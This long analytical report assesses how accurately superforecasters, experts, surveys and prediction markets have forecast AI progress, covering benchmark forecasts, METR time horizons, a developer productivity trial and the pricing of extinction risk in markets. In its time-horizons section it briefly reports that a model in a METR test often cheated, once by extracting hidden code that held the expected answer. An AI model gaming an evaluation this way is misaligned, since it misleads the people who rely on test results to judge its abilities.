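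On the logarithmic score, where closer to zero is better, the experts scored ln 0.086, or about −2.45, and the superforecasters ln 0.023, or about −3.77. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored −0.69. The gap of 1.32 between the groups is the logarithm of 3.7, the ratio in the last column of the table. The groups look much more alike on the Brier score, where lower is better, with 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. The difference could still matter in practice, because a ministry that prepared for every development with at least a 5% chance would have prepared for this one on the experts' advice but not on the superforecasters'.

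One source of the error was that the superforecasters misjudged the current state of AI, which people with contacts in the industry were better placed to know. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run of any AI system by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median AI expert expected about $65 million. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which put spending at about $60 million already. GPT-4 probably cost roughly that much. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, but did not announce it until the following March. The superforecasters' figure for 2024 was therefore probably too low even for 2022.

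The experts' knowledge of the present helped them less in forecasting the rate of change. Epoch AI estimated that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year. Both groups gave much lower ranges, 6% to 11% for the superforecasters and 6% to 20% for experts from all fields.

### Accuracy across all subjects

Across all 38 resolved questions, however, which also covered biological weapons, nuclear weapons and energy, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

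Forecasts about climate technology were wrong in the opposite direction, overestimating progress, though here the superforecasters were closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

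Neither group's members individually beat the two mechanical rules of predicting no change and extrapolating past trends. The Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. On such questions a forecaster can hardly improve on the rules and has many ways to do worse, for instance by giving a 10% probability to an event that deserved 1%. The result still weakens the case for paying for forecasts, since extrapolating a trend costs almost nothing.

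The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, enough to move a forecaster from the middle of the field to roughly the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that the median also beat a forecast of "no change", but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

An invented example shows where the gain comes from. Five people give an event probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores average 0.08, mostly because of the person who said 60%, while the median forecast of 10% scores 0.01. Suppose instead that the event happens. The individual scores then average 0.69 and the median scores 0.81, which is worse, because taking the median discards the forecast of the one person who thought the event likely. (The mean of the probabilities, unlike the median, can never have a worse Brier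 score than the forecasters' average score.) The median will therefore look especially good on a set of questions where few of the events happen. For surprises such as the Olympiad result, the outlying forecasts are also worth examining.

### Why good habits failed on AI

Superforecasters typically start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and then adjust for the details of the case. They also tend to doubt that much will change before the deadline. These habits protect them from a mistake that specialists are prone to, which is thinking an outcome is likely because they can describe in detail how it would happen. Someone who works on carbon capture, for example, can explain exactly how the industry might grow thirtyfold in two years. Such growth usually comes late or not at all, so a superforecaster who never heard the explanation usually forecasts more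 accurately.

The difficulty with AI was deciding which history to use as a base rate. Several teams argued that enthusiasts had been promising human-level machines for decades and had always been wrong. That history is a reasonable guide to promises about human-level machines, but these questions were about test scores, which had a short and very different history. The best published score on MATH rose from about 7% in early 2021 to about 50% by the end of June 2022. Anyone who started from those scores would have expected rapid progress, even without any theory about AI.

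Scepticism about change also works best when the causes of change stay the same. In 2022 they were changing, because companies were rapidly increasing their spending on larger models, and larger models had so far been reliably better. Participants who expected less from AI argued that these gains would soon tail off, or that regulation or a shortage of data would stop them. Any of this was possible, but judging how likely it was required some familiarity with how the models improved, which forecasters could lack even if they had accurately predicted elections and the price of gold.

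This account deserves some suspicion because it explains the results so neatly. If AI progress had stalled in 2023, it would have been just as easy to explain that the superforecasters were right because they relied on base rates and ignored the hype.

### Are experts better at forecasting AI?

The experts gave higher probabilities to all four AI results. If the results were independent, an observer who began by trusting both groups equally could multiply the ratios in the table and would now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they were not independent, because MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, and a single better model can raise all three scores. If those three scores reflect one event, language models improving faster than people expected, they favour the experts by only 2 or 3 to 1.

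The Olympiad result is weaker evidence than it appears. Forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win gold and, as with other questions with distant deadlines, an early resolution could only favour those who expected faster progress.

The forecasts behind all four results also erred in the same direction, so the results cannot show whether the experts knew more about AI or just expected fast progress in general. Anybody who expected more from AI than the superforecasters did would have beaten them, including someone who expected far too much. The climate questions suggest that this concern is real, because the experts there also expected faster progress than the superforecasters and were less accurate as a result. They were different experts, but people who devote their careers to a technology may generally expect a lot from it, and AI happened to be the technology that progressed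 quickly. Recruiting effective altruists may have strengthened the effect, since they had been discussing rapid AI progress for years.

Another weakness is that few AI specialists answered each shorter-run question, because participants answered only some of these questions. The experts' forecast on whether AGI would exist by 2030 came from five people.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes some supporting evidence from outside the XPT, an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters kept underestimating it. Most of these forecasters were presumably different people from those in the XPT,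 so the contrast between the groups probably isn't due to how the XPT recruited its participants. But MATH was again one of the benchmarks and the years overlap, so the experiment is largely a second test on the same burst of progress. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and from the crowd on Metaculus, which anyone can join, so following AI closely may matter more than being a professional.

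Karger also told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, before the Institute had scored the questions, that experts might be more accurate on AI. He had already seen how the forecasts of training costs were going, so his prediction was not entirely blind, but it makes it less likely that the researchers found the pattern only by searching the results for one.

For a forecast of next year's AI benchmarks, it makes sense to give the experts more weight than the superforecasters, perhaps two or three times as much. The tournament results don't justify ignoring the superforecasters, and they don't show that experts are better at judging what AI will do to society.

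### The questions that resolve in 2030

Some of the next questions are about the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services, and American spending on computer research. Others are about when the first advanced AI system will become publicly known. The median AI expert predicted 2046, and the median superforecaster predicted 2060.

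The economic questions address the disagreement between the AI experts and the superforecasters more directly than any benchmark does. Karger found that the two groups mostly agreed AI would become very capable this century but disagreed about the consequences. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. If by 2030 AI systems have far exceeded the forecasts while employment and the software industry have barely departed from their old trends, the superforecasters will have underestimated the technology but been right, so far, that societies absorb it slowly.

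The experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence. The climate questions should provide more. They include the cost of hydrogen and the amount of carbon captured from the air, where the experts have already been too optimistic once. They also include the shares of electricity from solar and wind power, where progress might prove the experts' optimism right.

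The 2030 questions will also be useful because they will test both groups' forecasts nearly eight years out, while the 38 questions graded so far resolved in less than three years. The Institute plans another comparison in 2050.

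## Forecasts about one year ahead

Forecasters since the 2022 tournament have been able to use systems such as ChatGPT every day, and many of their forecasts for only a year or so ahead can already be checked. These forecasts were fairly accurate on benchmarks. On other questions they were sometimes wrong by a factor of two or more, and not always because the forecasters underestimated AI.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

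Around the end of 2024, AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came from its newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, describes the respondents as fairly junior. Of the 73% who reported some professional or academic experience of AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the corresponding date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something like human extinction.

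Half of the survey was about benchmarks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, so two of the starting scores changed substantially.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | faults in real software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
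| Cybench | hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, but the near-perfect one for FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast was around 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and around 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined median happened to be almost exactly right. The OSWorld result is also hard to interpret, because a major update in July 2025 changed most of the benchmark's tasks.

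The forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Among the few dozen respondents who explained their answers, some did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing a high score because it would suggest that their models were good at hacking.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained it. That looks like excellent calibration, but there were only five outcomes. For company revenue, 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

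| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium | low | 60% | yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to high | medium | 30% | yes |
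| OpenAI raises its model autonomy rating to medium | low | 65% | yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion rating to high | medium | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself, because its starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The rest of the error arose because forecasters underestimated sales growth, which was about 4.8-fold in a year.

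Respondents predicted public concern less accurately than the "no change" rule did. They expected concern to rise about fivefold, but it rose by about half. Many probably just picked a small round number, though some predicted a surge of alarm over jobs and safety that didn't happen.

The forecasts of risk ratings are harder to assess, because only three questions resolved and they were as much about OpenAI's decisions as about its models' abilities. The median forecasts on those questions have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Respondents doubted that OpenAI would want to report higher risks. On biology, they also doubted that a chatbot could give a non-expert much help.

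Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did better on benchmarks than on revenue because they had better data to extrapolate from. Two other differences probably helped. Companies deliberately train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress steadier, while revenue depends on millions of customers. Unlike revenue, a percentage score also cannot exceed 100, which limits how much a forecast can underestimate it.

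A year of accurate benchmark forecasts gives almost no reason to favor the respondents who expected AI to match people at everything by 2030 over those who expected it later. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worked on the survey, remarks that the good benchmark results would "naively" put AI on track to do this by 2030. But the respondents who expected it after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better, and the difference was small enough to be chance.

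The survey's 2026 round closed on 25 January and covers benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Nobody can score it fully until the year is over, but there is one early sign. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the 2025 survey, published separate forecasts for 2026 in January. By March, Cotra thought the ones about software engineering were already much too low.

### A panel of prominent experts

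The AI Digest survey accepted anyone who chose to take part. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, instead selected experts for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey that began in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they sought the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. The 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists from non-profit organisations. This avoids relying on one enthusiastic community, but it selects people for their prominence rather than their accuracy.

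Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions as the experts. In the first three surveys, the experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, with the experts expecting slightly more progress. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, experts had given the AI results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The public expected less progress than either group in the surveys. The median expert thought AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public thought 50%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists did not differ systematically, but disagreement between individual experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

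Experts and superforecasters were sometimes wrong even when they agreed. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, the median expert surveyed predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

### Time horizons

Both Cotra and the panel forecast a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as the human time increases. If the curve crosses 50% at tasks that take people two hours, the system has a "50% time horizon" of two hours. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires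 a higher success rate.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works alone. The system usually finishes much faster. The tasks are also self-contained and can be graded by a computer, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system can do any two-hour job. The people who set the times had never seen the project before, and an employee who knew the code might need far less than two hours.

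In January 2026 the longest 50% horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports having predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and Cotra went higher in case progress had sped up. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

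The panel's forecast was less bold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When it opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

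The panel's forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in just over eight months implies doubling about every seven months, which is close to the average rate from 2019 to 2025. Doubling every four months, the rate that recent news reports give for METR's original chart, would have led to more than six hours. The panel seems to have gone wrong by making a reasonable extrapolation from a trend that had probably already become steeper. The superforecasters' median date for the 80% horizon to reach eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

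The Mythos Preview figure is still the latest 80% measurement from METR's original tasks, because those tasks are too easy to measure newer models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on them unreliable. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit. In a test later that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how the testers treated such attempts.

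METR introduced longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The figure is presumably for a 50% success rate, and METR estimated most of the human times rather than measuring them. It is still well above Cotra's median forecast, and the best models have almost certainly passed the panel's forecast of 3.5 hours at an 80% success rate.

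The new tests also included work that a computer can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. On those tasks the 80% horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, whereas extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap may come from real tasks that nobody could have completed as described. Even so, forecasts that are too cautious about METR's benchmark can be too optimistic when read as forecasts about ordinary office work.

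### When the wording decides the answer

In its first survey, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Members estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute reported the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance of that scenario, which members had not been asked to estimate.

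The pseudonymous writer titotal showed why estimating the chance of rapid progress differs from predicting what share of the panel will report it. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to report it if it happens, and 10% to report it if it doesn't. Because the institute scores answers by squared error, the expert's best answer is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, rather than 20%. If the institute scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 10%.

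At least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question, and others probably did too, so it is unclear what the 23% measures. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking the question this way because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, and nobody could then score a direct probability. Titotal's suggestion of asking both questions seems better, since answers to the direct one would at least show what experts think. A commenter on the post pointed out that even the slow scenario included robots that load dishwashers in some homes, so members who expected less than that had no lower option. These criticisms concern one question out of 18, but that question came closest to asking how soon AI would transform the world.

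A clearly worded question can also produce a misleading forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that closed on 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. The institute was right to follow its rule, but the order would have badly surprised anyone who used the forecast to judge how soon governments would step in.

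### A slowdown that nobody predicted

Most of the errors so far came from expecting too little of AI, but people expected far too much of it in an experiment in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude models.

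The researchers collected forecasts before measuring how long the work took. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the economists' forecast implied 61 minutes with it, the AI researchers' 62 and the programmers' own 76. The measured time was 119 minutes, with a confidence interval of 102 to 139. The size of the slowdown is therefore uncertain, but all three forecasts are far below that range. After finishing, the programmers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

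The economists and AI researchers had a detailed description of the trial and an incentive to be accurate. They may have relied on earlier experiments, two of which had found speed-ups of 56% and 21%. Their forecasts fall almost exactly midway between those figures. But the earlier experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server. The METR programmers worked on projects they knew well, which had strict quality standards and averaged more than a million lines of code. That left less for AI to add, and the forecasters don't seem to have adjusted enough for it. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, so unfamiliarity with it may also have slowed them down.

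This result shows the risk of correcting for past errors by simply expecting more from AI. Somebody who had raised their forecast for this trial because forecasters underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament would have done even worse. The result also makes growth in AI sales harder to interpret. Epoch AI tentatively reads that growth as a sign that AI is becoming useful faster than expected, but customers can also pay for a tool that slows them down if they believe, as the programmers did, that it saves them time.

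METR tried to repeat the trial later in 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) found that ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, and that 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no change. By then many programmers refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

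Asking people how much AI speeds up their work is easier than running a trial, but less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial involved different people, and value is not the same as speed, but the contrast is a reason for caution about self-reports. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

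METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the refusals by letting everyone use AI. The pilot randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast, needing about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Since nobody worked without AI, the pilot cannot show whether the economists' forecast of 39% less time would be right today.

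## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms take forecasts from anyone every day, so they have far more resolved questions than any survey or panel. Their record is good on politics and economics but weaker on AI. Market prices on extinction are almost useless for inferring what traders believe.

### From a price to a probability

On Kalshi and Polymarket, two large American exchanges, traders buy and sell the kind of $1 contracts described earlier. If a contract costs 60 cents, a trader who gives the event a 70% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, and one who gives it a 50% chance expects to gain 10 cents by betting against it. Their trades move the price until demand on the two sides is equal.

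The resulting price can differ from the traders' average opinion. Suppose 100 traders each stake $100 at a price of 60 cents. Each $1 payout combines 60 cents from a trader betting on the event with 40 cents from one betting against it, so 60 traders must be on one side and 40 on the other. The 60 may put the chance anywhere above 60%, and the 40 anywhere below it, so the average belief could be anywhere from 36% to 84%. The economist Charles Manski made this argument in 2006. It implies that only a track record can justify reading prices as probabilities.

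Metaculus is a forecasting platform rather than a market. Its users enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In 2023 it also calculated the "Metaculus Prediction" by giving more weight to users with good records and then moving the result away from 50%. Metaculus took this last step, called extremising, because people who each say 70% may have different evidence, and their combined evidence would justify more than 70%.

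### Accuracy on all subjects

Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues (PNAS, 2026) tested forecasts on about a million resolved questions from Kalshi, Polymarket, Metaculus and the play-money site Manifold. The questions covered twelve subjects and ran for anywhere from hours to years. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes the main result: events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. The study's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, reports that the forecasts were already well calibrated early on, when little information was available.

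Forecasts overestimated the chance of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated it in elections, according to *Tel Aviv University study*, a Hebrew news report (Blizovsky, 2026). Technology includes much more than AI, so the finding is only a loose guide to AI questions.

Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration alone is a poor standard, as the example of the papal conclave showed earlier. The Brier score can be split to show calibration and informativeness separately:

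Brier score = calibration error + unpredictability of the questions − resolution

Resolution here measures how far the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Suppose two perfectly calibrated forecasters predict a set of matches in which half the listed teams win, so the unpredictability is 0.25. One says 50% each time and scores 0 + 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. The other says 90% or 10%, is right nine times in ten, and scores 0 + 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

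Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, looked more closely at when prices mislead, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le fitted this equation to groups of trades:

log odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log odds implied by the price

Prices match frequencies if *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, and are too close to 50% if *b* is above 1. On Kalshi, the average *b* was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 more than a month before. With *a* at 0 and *b* at 1.32, a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of about 5%, so unlikely distant events tend to be overpriced. Political prices were too close to 50% at nearly every time before closing. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before closing corresponded to a probability of about 83%. Short-term weather prices were too extreme. Le warns that roughly half of the variation between groups may be noise.

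None of Le's six subjects is technology, so the study can't be used to correct market prices on AI. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reports Brier scores of 0.103 for Polymarket and 0.192 for Kalshi on science, technology and health combined. The report's percentages imply only about 30 or 40 markets in this category on each exchange, and the questions differed, so the gap may mean little.

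Servan-Schreiber's main finding is that Hypermind, a play-money market that awards modest prizes to its best traders, is about as accurate as the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Hypermind's Brier score was 0.119 over twelve years and 1,141 markets. After an adjustment for the mix of subjects, Polymarket's was 0.155 and Kalshi's 0.151. Because the report comes from Hypermind and compares different questions, Servan-Schreiber concludes only that the three are about equally accurate. That is still evidence against the common belief that traders need to risk real money to produce good probabilities.

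### The record on AI

In 2023, Metaculus reviewed all its resolved AI questions, after its performance on a smaller set had been judged near chance in an outside analysis. The review covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 that asked for a number or date. Metaculus scored the second kind with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which averages the Brier scores across every possible threshold ("will the answer be below 10? below 11?"). Lower is better on both measures.

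| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Median of users | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed guess | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The median forecast of Metaculus users was 17% better than an uninformed guess on yes-or-no questions and 44% better on numbers and dates. Metaculus is right that 0.207 need not be a bad score. Even exactly correct probabilities would have scored worse nearly a quarter of the time, because many of them were close to 50%. Extremising the forecasts helped on yes-or-no questions but not on numbers, where one of the review's authors found that the worst forecasts were already overconfident.

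The uninformed guess is a very easy baseline to beat, though. It assigns 50% to every yes-or-no question and, on other questions, spreads the probability evenly over the range the question's writer chose, so a wide range makes any sensible forecast look good. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did worse than the rules of predicting no change and extrapolating the trend. Comparing Metaculus with those rules would be much more informative.

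The direction of the errors is clearer in a separate set of 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 had resolved, and Prieto (2023) graded them in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no overall bias. Forecasters also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the value of technology companies, though this could be chance.

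Prieto doubts that all these measures are informative about AI. One of them tracked the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. The split still matters when correcting forecasts, because the PNAS result suggests lowering probabilities on technology questions, which would have made a forecast of a benchmark score worse.

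The tournament's scores were mediocre despite the prize money. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which zero equals an uninformed guess and higher is better. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's questions about numbers and dates. About 70% of the forecasts beat an uninformed guess. Accuracy did not vary with the number of forecasters or the question's time horizon. A smaller group of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts had scored 1.77 on an earlier set of 11 such questions, but those questions may have been easier.

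Forecasters on Hypermind made larger errors on benchmarks. In Jacob Steinhardt's experiment, which began in 2021, they expected the best score on MATH, the set of competition problems, to be 12.7% by June 2022, and it was 50.3%. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberately altered pictures. Hypermind is generally about as accurate as the big exchanges, so a good general record evidently doesn't guarantee a good one on AI benchmarks.

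Newer forecasts have mostly been too low as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but that the companies passed $100 billion in July. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best score on FrontierMath to be 75% by 2030, but it reached 94% by September. Todd, who also forecast too little progress, attributes this to progress speeding up in 2024. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster rate would last, so Todd often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Other forecasters may have done the same.

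### Why markets are weak on AI risk

Most of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within a few years. A market on whether AI will cause a disaster in the next decade has problems that even the most skilled traders would not fix.

The price of a long-term contract can differ from the probability traders assign to the event, because the contract ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 10% chance of happening within ten years, and that a safe bond pays 4% a year. A dollar in ten years is then worth about 68 cents today. A contract that pays $1 if the event happens is worth 10% of that, or about 7 cents, and a contract that pays $1 if it does not happen is worth 90%, or about 61 cents. Nobody gains by buying the first contract for more than 7 cents or the second for more than 61. Since the two prices add up to $1, the first can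 be anywhere between 7 and 39 cents and traders will have no reason to correct it. Kalshi pays some interest on open positions, which narrows the range.

Few people trade on AI. Asterisk (2026) published an analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket by the head of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. About 90% of the money on Kalshi is bet on sports. The analysis counted dozens of AI markets with $25 million in total trades, mostly on which company will have the best model on a given date. Markets on wars, epidemics, bank failures and similar risks had $3.8 billion. More trading was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, which would include long-dated questions about AI danger. Kalshi's early markets on COVID-19 show what can happen when there is little trading. They attracted about $8,000 each, and one gave a 3% chance to a level of German cases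 that was exceeded within weeks because of the Omicron variant.

Ambiguous wording can also make a contract hard to settle. *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, discusses a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would be out of power in Iran, which counted him as out if something prevented him from fulfilling his duties. Read literally, that might have included being stuck in a lift for half an hour. Kalshi has a member of staff decide such cases, while Polymarket relies on votes by holders of a cryptocurrency token, some of whom may have bet on the outcome. A contract on "AGI" or "loss of control" would cause worse disputes. Even markets on the simple question of which AI model is best usually depend on Arena, a site where users vote for the answer they prefer, and according to the Asterisk analysis, AI experts do not consider Arena credible.

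Employees of AI companies know about test results and release dates before anyone else, and could bet on them. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) describes a similar problem with the Nobel Peace Prize. Bets on María Corina Machado surged hours before she won in October 2025, and Norwegian officials investigated. Insider trading makes a price more accurate, but often only at the last moment, too late to be of much use for planning. Outsiders who suspect they are trading against a company's staff also have good reason to stay away, and a market needs their money. Some employees could also delay a release to win a bet.

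Extinction is the hardest case for prediction markets, because nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that it happens. A hypothetical contract might pay $100 if AI kills everyone within ten years, with a bet on extinction costing $10 and a bet against it costing $90.

| What happens | Trader who bet on extinction | Trader who bet against it |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | loses $10 | gains $10 |
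| Everyone dies | wins $90 but cannot spend it | loses $90 but would have had no use for it |

A trader who puts the chance of extinction at 30% expects, on paper, to make $20 from a bet that gains $90 if extinction happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. But the trader can spend money only if humanity survives, and in that case the bet loses $10 and the opposite bet gains $10. Anyone who cares only about money they can use should therefore bet against extinction, even if they put its chance at 99%.

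Nobody could collect on a winning bet on extinction, which would drive the price of that bet to zero if it were not for interest. At 4% a year, $100 in ten years is worth about $68 today, so nobody will pay more than $68 for a contract that pays $100 if humanity survives the decade, and the price of betting on extinction can stay as high as $32. Any price from zero to $32 is consistent with any belief about the danger, so a price of $5 or $20 is little evidence about AI risk, though it may reflect interest rates.

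One remedy is to pay the pessimist first, who can then spend the money before the predicted disaster. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. The bet is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so its terms depend on Yudkowsky's need for cash and Caplan's trust in being repaid, as well as on their views of AI.

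### What interest rates might reveal

If expecting the end of the world is a reason to borrow, then the price of borrowing might show how many people expect it. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish developed this idea in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), whose title refers to the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know. They used a standard equation from economics, which in simplified form is:

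*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *θg*

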